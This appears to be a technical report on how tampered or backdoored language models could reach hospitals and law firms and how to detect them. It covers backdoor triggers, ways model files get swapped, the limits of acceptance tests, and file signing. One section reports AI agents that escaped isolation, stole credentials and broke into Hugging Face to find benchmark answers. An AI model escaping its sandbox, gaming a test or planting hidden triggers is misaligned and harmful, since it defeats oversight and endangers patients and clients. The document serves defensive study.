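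An edited model could cite a real case, with the right name, court and year, but misstate what the court decided. AI systems sometimes invent cases, which a lawyer can catch by looking up the citation, but only someone who read the judgment would notice this error.

Tian and Rizoiu studied false posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit on purpose, but the posts claimed more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a model on passages that gave the correct number but described the people as arrested for arson. The model then repeated the claim about arrests in 7 of 12 answers. It never did so after training on passages with the correct legal wording. The test was small and involved training on false text, but it shows that a model can pick up a false legal description while the easily checked detail next to it stays correct.

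If the misstated holding reaches a court, the opposing lawyers or the judge will probably find the error within weeks, since both have reason to read the case. The firm can correct its filing, though its reputation will suffer somewhat and the court may penalize it. The error is more dangerous in private advice because no opponent reads it. A client who wrongly believes the law is against them may accept a poor settlement, and courts rarely reopen a settlement because one side had bad advice.

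An edit that makes a model prefer a particular contract clause may not produce any false statements. Suppose a firm represents companies that buy software, and its drafting assistant proposes capping the supplier's liability at one month's fees, when the firm would normally ask for a year's. Both caps are lawful and appear in real contracts. The supplier's lawyers have no reason to object, because the lower cap favours their client. An experienced negotiator could notice the change, or a colleague who compared the draft with the firm's standard wording. Otherwise the clause may attract no attention until the software fails, possibly years later.

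Before the contract is signed, the firm can fix the clause by retyping it. Afterwards, it generally needs the supplier's agreement, and the supplier will want something in return. The firm would also have to check every other contract the assistant helped draft. The clause is therefore potentially the most expensive of the three cases, even though each contract may look fine on its own.

Some indirect evidence suggests that an edit can shift preferences as well as facts. Chen and colleagues planted single stereotypes in Llama-3, then asked it questions that gave too little information for a fair answer. After one edit about gender, the model's rate of biased answers about race rose from 29.6% to 51.1% on average. Preferences about contract terms may behave differently, and nobody seems to have tested them.

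### Does retrieval from trusted sources solve the problem?

Suppliers of medical and legal assistants can reasonably reply that their products use retrieval instead of relying on the model's memory. When a user asks a question, the system searches a trusted collection, such as statutes or drug package inserts, and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages and usually links to them. If the statute in the prompt gives six years, an edit to the weights that changes the figure to twelve should not affect the answer.

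Retrieval helps with ordinary errors, as the package inserts did in the Shanghai hospital's system. It would also override a planted error only if the model follows the prompt over its weights when the two conflict. Chen and colleagues tested this in reverse by putting false statements in the prompts of five unedited models. On average, the models repeated 92% of the everyday falsehoods and 89% of the specialist ones. Llama-3 repeated fewer, at 76% and 60%.

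The same tendency should usually help a correct passage override a planted falsehood when the question is simple. But these tests used false text that contradicted what a model had learned normally, and a planted fact might be easier or harder to override than one learned that way. Researchers should test edited models with correct passages, since hospitals and law firms would use them that way.

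Models are also worse at applying a supplied fact than at repeating it. When Mao and colleagues put changed facts in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the new fact 93% of the time but answered only 29% of multi-step questions correctly. Methods that split the question into steps raised this to as much as 69%. DeepSeek-R1's best score fell from 70% when the collection held one changed case to 46% when it held about 3,000. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but applying supplied facts is likely to be their weak point too.

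An edited legal assistant could retrieve the right section, quote "six years" correctly, and then count from the day the client discovered the breach. In an ordinary English contract claim, time normally runs from the breach itself, so the deadline would be wrong even though a lawyer who checked the quotation would find it accurate.

Errors can also enter before the model sees any passage. Some systems search with the user's words, which an edit to the model can't affect. In others, the model writes the search query or decides whether to search at all. An edited model that treats every contract as a deed might search for the rule on deeds and cite it correctly. Han and colleagues note that repeated searches for the same question can return different results when the prompt changes. They also warn that a manipulated model could steer users to incorrect information even with retrieval, though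 they did not test this.

Omission is probably the hardest failure to catch. An edited model could leave a dangerous interaction out of its summary of a package insert, while every sentence in the summary is true and links to the right page. The pharmacist would have to read the insert to find the missing warning, which is the task the assistant is mainly meant to save time on.

The document collection an assistant retrieves from also needs protection. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that adds false statements to the collection without changing the model. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests how legal models perform on passages with subtly altered dates, scope or relations between precedents. Han and colleagues point out that outdated material can lead to wrong answers even if no one has tampered with the collection.

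Retrieval would help most with the limitation period, because the number is set in one short official text that a lawyer can read in a minute. It would help less with the precedent, because the judgment may run to a hundred pages and the lawyer is using the assistant to avoid reading them all. For the contract clause, no statute or judgment specifies which lawful wording a client should prefer. A firm could keep its own collection of approved clauses and have the assistant copy them word for word. Ordinary document-comparison software, which doesn't depend on the model, would then show any change.

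## Where could an edit enter, and has it happened?

An edit can harm a patient or client only if the altered file reaches the assistant their doctor or lawyer uses. Someone could alter or swap the file at six points along the way, and the access needed varies widely.

| Point of entry | Access needed | Would the copy differ from the official release? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Permission to change the model before release | No |
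| The repository | The publisher's login, or control of the repository's servers | Yes, but the official page would offer the altered file |
| A look-alike or reused account name | A free account | Yes |
| A third party's conversion or merge | A free account | Yes, but so would an honest conversion |
| The supplier | An engineer's normal access | Yes, but so would honest fine-tuning |
| The organisation's own storage | Permission to replace files on one server | Yes |

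An engineer at the developer could change the weights just before release, and the company would publish the edited model as the genuine one. Comparing a downloaded copy with the published one would not reveal the edit, because both would contain it. The same is true of poisoned training data.

An outsider could reach nearly as many users by taking over the developer's account on Hugging Face. A single access token, which is a long password that programs use to log in, can be enough, and people sometimes make tokens public by accident. In its technical report on a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI says one of its AI agents found 14 users' credentials in a single public dataset and confirmed that they gave write access. A model replaced this way would keep the same name and web page. The developer's signature could expose the swap, but only if users checked it.

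An attacker who uploads an edited model under a look-alike name doesn't need a stolen password, but reaches only people who pick the wrong file. PoisonGPT, for example, used a name with one letter missing. If a developer gives up an account name and the repository lets someone else register it, software that still requests the old address could fetch the new owner's file. This is harder to notice than a look-alike name because the spelling is correct.

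People who publish converted models or merges, which combine the weights of two or more models, have an advantage over other outsiders because users expect their files to differ from the original. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting how well it does its tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. This can happen by accident, so a converted model that behaves badly wasn't necessarily tampered with.

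Suppliers change models as part of their job. A single engineer at a supplier could affect every hospital or law firm that buys the product, and those customers could compare it with the original only if the supplier provided one.

The last opportunity comes after the download, when an IT contractor or intruder who can write to the organisation's own server could replace the model file. OpenAI had a similar problem with software in July 2026. Its agents got an internal download store to save content they controlled under the name of a trusted software package. Any machine that later requested that package could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A hospital that loads its model by name from an internal store could receive an edited model in the same way.

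### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model, which was responsible for most of the intrusion. Redwood Research, which examined the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI, counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated.

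The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages. They then looked for the benchmark's solutions, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face. On 11 July, one agent uploaded a dataset that, when processed, caused Hugging Face's servers to return private files, including credentials.

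According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They also gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they changed one private code repository and proposed adding the change to its main version, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face cut off their access the same day.

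Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, which helped the companies realise they were probably investigating the same incident.

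Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It was more definite about the company's own software, which it called "verified clean". Hugging Face's technical timeline, published on 27 July, was also more definite about the models. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to the benchmark, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

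The checks behind this conclusion, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises them, were:

- Hugging Face's published packages and container images, which are bundles of ready-to-run software, matched their expected digests.
- A review of the company's code repositories found no unauthorised changes.
- The agents had read an internal database but had not written to it.
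- Network logs ruled out bulk extraction of data.

These checks mostly concern Hugging Face's own software and whether data left the company. The most direct check for the models would compare the stored files with digests recorded before the attack, but noze's summary does not mention such a comparison. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the database finding covers only the machines Hugging Face examined, and that finding no unauthorised package does not show that the agents lacked write access. The agents did have write access to some of the company's code.

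Hugging Face is probably right that nobody altered the models. The agents were looking for test answers and had no obvious use for an edited model. They were also fairly cautious. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline said that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service was a simulated run (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

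That is less reassuring about the next intruder, who might want to change a popular model. It is unclear whether these agents gained enough access to do so. They were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. According to noze, several of the company's security tools detected signs of the attack, but the company did not connect them while it was happening.

### A fake OpenAI model

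Two months earlier, attackers had used Hugging Face to spread malware without breaking into it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes malicious code that a security company found in the repository on 7 May 2026. The repository's page copied the description of OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter model almost word for word, but told users to run an included program. On Windows computers, this program installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

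The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two simple patterns, such as a first and last name followed by digits. The number of people who ran the program is therefore unknown, and probably far smaller than the download count.

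This attack used malicious code, not a weight edit, but someone distributing an edited model would also need people to trust the wrong file. These attackers made theirs look both official and popular. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under a related account that contained nearly the same malicious program. Several had names that made them look like compressed or merged versions of well-known models, including Qwen3.6. A hospital looking for a smaller Qwen file could easily come across something similar.

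Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the software company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on the site, or less than 0.04%. That figure can't be used to estimate the number of harmful weight edits, because scans for malicious code can miss them.

### What the 2026 demonstrations cost

Three demonstrations from 2026 suggest that harmful models are now cheap to make. In July, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, used ten training examples to make an open-weight model write code that attackers could exploit. Digital Trends reports that this took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones, so paying for a bigger model would not protect a hospital.

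In October, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it disclosed a project's credentials. According to Help Net Security, the researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a model altered this way. One demonstration is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but most security tools do look for malicious programs or network traffic, not changes in a model's answers.

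Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe studied a memory component that some newer models use to retrieve what they learned in training. They planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to the memory component of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A change this small may have little effect on the rest of the model, but the percentage alone doesn't show how hard the backdoor would be to detect.

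None of these experiments involved medical or legal advice, and two of the three concerned coding assistants. But they show that altering a model no longer takes much money or computing power. Getting the altered model into a particular hospital or law firm is probably harder than making it, so controls on where files come from could help more than trying to keep editing techniques secret.

### Does it matter if the model is Chinese?

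Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, notes that Chinese-built models had overtaken American ones in cumulative Hugging Face downloads by mid-2025. Many Western companies run these open-weight models on their own machines so that their data does not go to China. Kaplan objects that this treats the network as the threat, when the model itself may be directing an agent with access to the company's tools.

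Help Net Security quotes further concerns from researchers at F5 Labs, a security research group. They say that developers mostly do not disclose their training data, that outsiders have no guarantee that the training process was sound, and that a developer could have fine-tuned the model for undisclosed reasons. These worries are reasonable, but they are about what a developer could do. A Chinese hospital could raise much the same objections to Meta's Llama. F5 Labs also points out that the concerns are not limited to China, and says of models including Llama, Google's Gemma and those from Mistral that none is "without security limitations".

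The demonstrations don't settle the matter either. ProjectDiscovery used a Chinese model, Alibaba's, but added the backdoor itself. There is better evidence that a model's origin can affect its politics, since the laboratory that made Snowdon retrained Qwen3.5 partly to change its political leanings. But a political slant that appears in ordinary tests is different from a hidden backdoor.

During the July break-in, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety rules blocked much of the work, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. That was a sensible choice in an emergency, but it doesn't prove that the model is free of hidden faults. The attack came from an American company's models. Schneier wrote that if a Chinese company had been responsible, "This would be an international crisis."

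For hospitals and law firms, a model's national origin matters mainly at the first point of entry, the developer. If a government pressed a developer to plant a fault before release, every official copy would contain it. Some organisations may reasonably decide not to take that risk with a Chinese developer, especially for work that interests the Chinese government. But choosing an American model does not protect against a dishonest converter or a contractor who replaces the file. A firm that wants to avoid Chinese models may also struggle to identify them, as the differing accounts of Thomson's origins show.

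### Are harmful edits rare, or just hard to find?

None of the incidents described here is a confirmed case of a harmful, undisclosed edit to a model people relied on. PoisonGPT came closest, but there is no sign that it harmed anyone.

People probably don't discover most such edits, so a lack of confirmed cases isn't strong evidence that they are rare. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that a tampered model can appear normal in most situations, and Digital Trends reports that there are few reliable ways to tell whether someone has manipulated one. A pharmacist who notices a wrong dose will probably treat it as an ordinary AI error and correct it. To confirm an edit, someone would have to keep the file, find the right original and investigate the difference.

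Suppose, for illustration, that each harmful edit has a 1% chance of becoming publicly known. The chance of having no known cases would be about 37% if there were 100 such edits and about 95% if there were five. Having no known cases would therefore favour five edits over 100, but only by a factor of about 2.6. If each edit had a 50% chance of becoming known, the chance of having no known cases would be about 3% with five edits and practically zero with 100.

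Poor detection doesn't show that harmful edits are common, either. The absence of confirmed cases is always at least slight evidence that there are fewer of them, because if no harmful edits existed, there would be no cases to confirm.

Another reason to expect fewer weight edits than malicious programs is that fewer attackers would profit from them. Thieves can quickly profit from stolen passwords and cryptocurrency, but most would gain nothing from a wrong dose or filing deadline. Someone with a stake in a particular lawsuit or drug might gain a lot, and would be more likely to target one organisation's copy than a public repository. Searching Hugging Face would miss that kind of edit. Comparing publishers' releases with a random sample of the copies that hospitals and law firms run would give a much better estimate of how common edits are, although it would miss faults planted before release.

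## Why can an edited model pass acceptance tests?

Most hospitals test AI products before using them. *Validation and Trust* (2026), a survey of health-system leaders by the American hospital group UPMC and the research company KLAS, puts the share at 92%. The methods vary a lot. In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* of 25 organisations, some ran formal test cases with the supplier, others held a small pilot, and only 11 had somewhere to test an outside product. Tests like these can show that an assistant is useful and usually right. An assistant with an edit that changes one answer in ten thousand is still both, so it can pass even if everyone runs the tests honestly.

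### Benchmarks, expert review and pilots

The cheapest test is a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring guide. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 tasks built from Stanford doctors' requests for specialist advice. For US law, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 413 research questions, and Harvey has published more than 1,200 longer tasks.

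A safety benchmark may not test factual accuracy. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient questions on which a model scores highest by refusing or redirecting unsafe requests. A model that does this properly could still misstate a dose when a pharmacist asks an ordinary question.

Public comparisons may also leave out the product a buyer is using. A 2025 comparison of legal research tools used 200 questions (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, 2025), but neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part (LawSites, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025).

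Expert reviews are usually smaller because they take a lot of experts' time. Drozdov and colleagues' lawyers spent about four hours building each question. Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)* has 50 hard questions, marked by the firm's senior lawyers. The Australian firm Allens used 30 questions and put each to the model three times. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that lawyers at Thomson Reuters reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. OpenAI ran a much larger review before it released ChatGPT for Clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors tried 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate.

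In a pilot, staff use the product on real work for a few weeks. Gowling WLG's *A practical playbook for generative AI in legal practice* describes a 12-week pilot in 2025 in which more than 300 of the law firm's staff completed more than 1,200 tasks. They tested seven products, so each got only about 170 tasks if the tasks were split evenly. The staff caught invented content and wrong citations, so pilots can find common faults.

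### The chance of missing an edit

Suppose that a share p of the questions staff realistically ask would touch the edit. If testers draw n questions independently from the same mix, the chance that every one of them misses it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an edit affects 1 in 10,000 questions, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of touching the edit at least once, the testers would need about 30,000 questions. In general, they need roughly 3/p questions for a 95% chance, where p is the fraction of questions the edit affects.

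The table applies the formula to the tests above. It shows the chance that at least one question touches the edit.

| Test | Number of questions | Edit affects 1 question in 1,000 | Edit affects 1 question in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linklaters | 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Drozdov and colleagues | 413 | 34% | 4% |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,100 | 67% | 10% |
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 99% | 39% |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians review | 6,924 | 99.9% | 50% |

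These figures are mostly too optimistic, because none of the tests is a random sample of one hospital's or firm's own questions. Wu and colleagues' 1,100 tasks consist of 100 cases and ten variations on each. The variations rarely introduce a new subject, so the effective number of tasks is closer to 100, and the chance of triggering the rarer edit falls from 10% to about 1%. Someone planting an edit could also read a public benchmark first and choose a subject it doesn't cover. Drozdov and colleagues make this harder by publishing only five of their questions.

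Testers can also miss an edit even when they ask about the edited fact. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that ROME edits often fail on paraphrased questions, so the planted answer may not appear, and a reviewer may not notice it when it does. If the planted answer appears for half of these questions and reviewers notice half of those cases, the testers need about 120,000 questions instead of 30,000.

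A 1,000-question acceptance test will probably miss an edit that affects only one question in 10,000. But an assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day will get an affected question about once every ten days, or some 36 times a year, and a wrong answer could harm a patient or client.

An acceptance test can reveal an edit only if its questions bring out the fault. If the edit depends on a trigger that never occurs in the test, the testers will miss it, however many questions they ask.

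Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied small models that answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly. When a question began with a planted phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", a backdoored model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. Khilar notes that to find such a phrase by testing, "you would have to guess it". "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion sequences of that length.

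Testers can catch some backdoors triggered by a date or a document type if they set the assistant's clock to next year, or paste in the letterheads and templates that the organisation really uses. A backdoor triggered by an arbitrary phrase is harder to test for. It has to be left to scanners that examine the weights, and they may not find it either.

### How ordinary errors hide a planted one

Suppose a model gets 85% of 1,000 questions right. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary if the testers had drawn a different 1,000 questions, is

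√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. One changed answer moves the score by 0.1 points, so it disappears in the noise.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests calculating the smallest difference a test can reliably detect before deciding whether to run it. If two models each answer a separate set of 1,000 questions with about 85% accuracy, testers who compare only the average scores have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.5 points, or 45 answers per 1,000.

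The test may be even less precise than this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the real figure would be between 1.9 and 2.8 points.

Legal research tools still make enough mistakes that errors caused by an edit can easily go unnoticed. In Drozdov and colleagues' tests of 13 models, the best, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully right, with a standard error of 2.4 points, or about ten questions. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got 31.2%. One missing point or invalid citation failed the whole answer, and Opus 4.8 scored 85.4% with partial credit. The models came out between February and June 2026, so newer models probably do better.

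Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that retrieved legal texts before answering. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law. The paper appeared in August 2026, but it tested older models, namely GPT-4, GPT-5 and two open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. Drozdov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that found errors of this kind in 17 to 33% of answers from commercial legal tools.

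Wu and colleagues tested models on medical cases, mostly in May and June 2026, and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of the cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. An edit that made an assistant leave out a warning would therefore look like the most common kind of severe error.

Even a very low error rate doesn't rule out an edit. In the ChatGPT for Clinicians review, doctors rated 99.6% of 6,924 responses safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that they did not. One more bad response caused by an edit would hardly have stood out. Wu and colleagues write that expert review of sampled answers "cannot systematically detect the rare but severe failures" that matter most for safety.

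Reviewers can miss serious gaps in a well-written document. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) tested three models on clinical documents. The models met 87.5 to 100% of the requirements for format and style, but only 28.5 to 44.8% of those for reasoning and safety. A doctor who gives each document one overall mark could easily give a polished note a high mark even if it lacks the decisive point, whereas a checklist that scores each point separately would show the omission.

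### Comparing answers with a clean baseline

A clean baseline lets testers separate most of these ordinary errors from changes that someone made later. They ask the original and the deployed model the same questions and list every answer that differs. Suppose the original gets 850 of 1,000 questions right and the deployed model gets 849. The scores, 85.0% and 84.9%, are nearly the same, but the one answer on the list may give a doubled dose of paracetamol. If the deployed model had also corrected one of the original's errors, the scores would be identical and the list would have two entries.

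Statisticians call this a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it in general because it reduces noise at no extra cost. For two models A and B, the variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when both models tend to get the same questions wrong, as an original and a lightly edited copy would. If their answers match on every question, the variance is zero.

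A hospital should still not rely on a significance test here, because the test measures an average difference and a single answer can harm a patient. If one answer in 1,000 changes, the difference is 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about the same size, which is not significant. In the usual test for paired right-or-wrong answers, six answers would have to change, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. Someone therefore has to read the list of changed answers.

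The other main advantage of the comparison is that it needs no answer key. Two models can answer 30,000 real questions from the hospital's records without a doctor first writing the correct answers. If the models disagree in substance on 1% of the questions, pharmacists need to read 300 pairs of answers. Software has to pick out those disagreements, and it will make mistakes too. The automated marker that Drozdov and colleagues used had a false-negative rate of 7.0% and a false-positive rate of 5.6% on individual marking points, measured against the lawyers' majority view.

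There is some evidence that comparing a model with a clean version exposes tampering. Han and colleagues found many changed exam answers when they compared their edited Llama-3 with the original, but this was an easy case because they had planted so many falsehoods. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models and matched clean ones. General performance barely fell, but some of the backdoored models scored very differently from the clean ones on tests of truthfulness. An organisation could notice such a shift without knowing the trigger. However, these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and an edit to a single fact may be much harder to detect.

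Many buyers can't run the comparison themselves. Some executives in the UPMC survey said validation is difficult when the AI is built into a supplier's platform. A law firm that uses CoCounsel would have to ask Thomson Reuters to run it.

### What can go wrong with the comparison

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Testers can turn off this randomness so that the model always picks the most probable word, as Han and colleagues did. If the assistant will run with randomness on, testers should also ask each important question many times and compare how often each answer appears. An edit might increase the frequency of a wrong dose from one answer in 100 to one in five, which a single attempt would probably miss.

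Hardware and software cause smaller differences. Two processors, or two versions of the same program, may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. When two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one the model writes, and that word then changes the rest of the answer. The two models being compared should therefore run on the same machine with the same software, settings and prompts. If the assistant uses retrieval, both models should also get the same passages.

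*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks for the remaining noise by comparing a model with itself. If two runs of the clean baseline disagree on 20 of 1,000 questions, then 21 disagreements with the deployed model is not an unusual number, although someone should still read all 21. The method also compares models with a known difference, to confirm that the test can find one. A hospital could create such a difference harmlessly by instructing a spare copy of the original model to give one wrong dose.

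Some differences between the deployed model and the original will have innocent causes. Fine-tuning is supposed to change answers, and Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression can weaken safeguards. The comparison is easiest to interpret when the deployed model should behave almost exactly like the original.

Comparing the model with a clean baseline also misses an edit that none of the test questions trigger, because the two models then give the same answers. If each question has probability p of triggering the edit, the chance that all n questions miss it is still (1 − p)ⁿ. The comparison also can't expose a fault planted before release, since the baseline would contain it too.

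### Testing the facts that matter most

Hospitals and law firms can make sure they test certain facts by listing them and checking each one. A random question may have a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering the maximum dose of a particular drug, but that dose is always tested if it is on the list.

The list of questions can be long because the test is automated. Suppose a hospital picks 300 drugs and ten facts about each, such as the maximum dose and the main contraindications. That makes 3,000 questions, or 12,000 if it uses both the brand and the generic name and words each question in two ways. Questions about interactions would add more, since 300 drugs form 44,850 pairs. The hospital can check the answers against a drug reference database, which would also catch errors that the original model shares. It can also compare them with the clean baseline to see which errors are new.

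Severity is the best first criterion for choosing the list. Wu and colleagues had three doctors rate each possible action using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm, and called a harm severe only if all three agreed. *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, has a "critical" category that includes overdoses, ignored contraindications and stopping life-sustaining treatment. Aspirin for children, one of Han and colleagues' examples, clearly belongs on the list because it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but potentially fatal illness.

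A hospital or law firm should add questions to its acceptance test about facts that somebody might profit from changing, such as which drug to try first for high blood pressure. It should also add questions about facts that nobody would check later, such as legal deadlines that an edit could shorten.

A firm that handles 40 kinds of claim in three jurisdictions has only 120 limitation periods to test, and its diary system may already hold the right answers. The questions should include dates and ask for the last day to file, not just the length of the period. Separate questions should cover changes in the law. Sixty-six of Drozdov and colleagues' 413 questions depend on whether a rule is still good law.

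Direct questions are not enough to test medical assistants either, because many severe errors are omissions. The question "Is aspirin safe for a child with flu?" hints at the danger. A better test is to ask for a treatment plan for a feverish nine-year-old whose parents have aspirin at home, and see whether the assistant mentions the danger. Testers should run such cases with retrieval on and off, because a retrieved passage can hide an edit that will matter when the search finds nothing useful.

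The organisation should keep part of its list of test cases private and change the list periodically. When Wu and colleagues trained two models on their published cases, both scored nearly perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. A supplier who knew a hospital's whole list could produce the same effect, intentionally or not.

Targeted tests cover only what someone thought to list, and they work badly for matters of preference. Drozdov and colleagues understandably left out drafting choices with no single correct answer, but an edit that favours a weak liability clause would affect just such a choice. A firm could give the original and the deployed model the same drafting task 100 times each. If the original proposes a cap of one month's fees in five drafts and the deployed model does so in 60, the firm has good reason to investigate.

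## How does an organisation check that its copy matches the original release?

An organisation can compare its files with the publisher's to find changes that none of its test questions would reveal. The comparison takes minutes, needs no medical or legal knowledge, and catches a change to one weight as easily as a change to all of them. It works only for files that should be identical to the publisher's, so it suits a hospital that runs a release unmodified better than one that has fine-tuned it.

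### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing any part of the file gives a completely different digest. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words as stored differ by one bit. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its digest the same.

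A digest is useful only if the organisation has the right one to compare with. Someone who replaces a model in a repository can also replace the digest on its web page. The publisher can guard against this by signing the digest with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, and an attacker without the private key can't make a signature that passes. But attackers can sign files with their own keys, so the organisation has to know which public key belongs to the publisher.

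A model usually consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation, for signing them all together. The publisher lists every file and its digest in a manifest, signs the manifest, and supplies it as a separate file. Signing doesn't change the model, and the method works with any file format.

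Publishers can sign with a key they manage themselves or use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an account, such as a company email address. Sigstore issues certificates that expire quickly, so a thief has less time to misuse one. It also records signatures in a public log, which helps users verify signed files, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes signing models in a way similar to Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates in public logs. A publisher can search such a log for signatures it didn't make. An attacker could still sign a bad model, but it would be harder to do so secretly.

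*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, sorts signed claims about models into three kinds. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a generic property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. A hospital can check an integrity claim by computing the digest itself, and a test score by repeating the test if it is public. It usually has to trust a provenance claim, because the signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true.

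### The check, step by step

The organisation first needs to identify the exact release. Its records should include the full repository name and the revision, which is the repository's identifier for one fixed set of files. A name like "Llama 3.1" is not enough, because it covers several sizes and versions, and a publisher can change the files under the same name. Many of the leading Chinese hospitals that announced an assistant did not give the model's version. If they didn't record it privately either, they would not know which release to compare their copy with.

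The organisation then gets the publisher's digests, or the public key for checking them, from a source separate from the download. *Granite trust, safety and security*, published on IBM's website, lists the fingerprints of IBM's signing certificates. A hospital that downloaded one of IBM's Granite models from Hugging Face can compare these with the fingerprint of the certificate supplied there, so an intruder would have to change both sites to fool the hospital.

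NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has users download the model, its signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An intruder with full control of the service might be able to replace all three. A hospital could reduce this risk by confirming the certificate with NVIDIA by phone and keeping a copy for later checks.

The organisation then verifies the signature and checks whose key made it. With the tool described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user specifies the expected identity and the service that vouches for it. For older Granite models, for example, the identity must be a particular IBM email address. Without this identity check, a valid signature from a stranger would pass.

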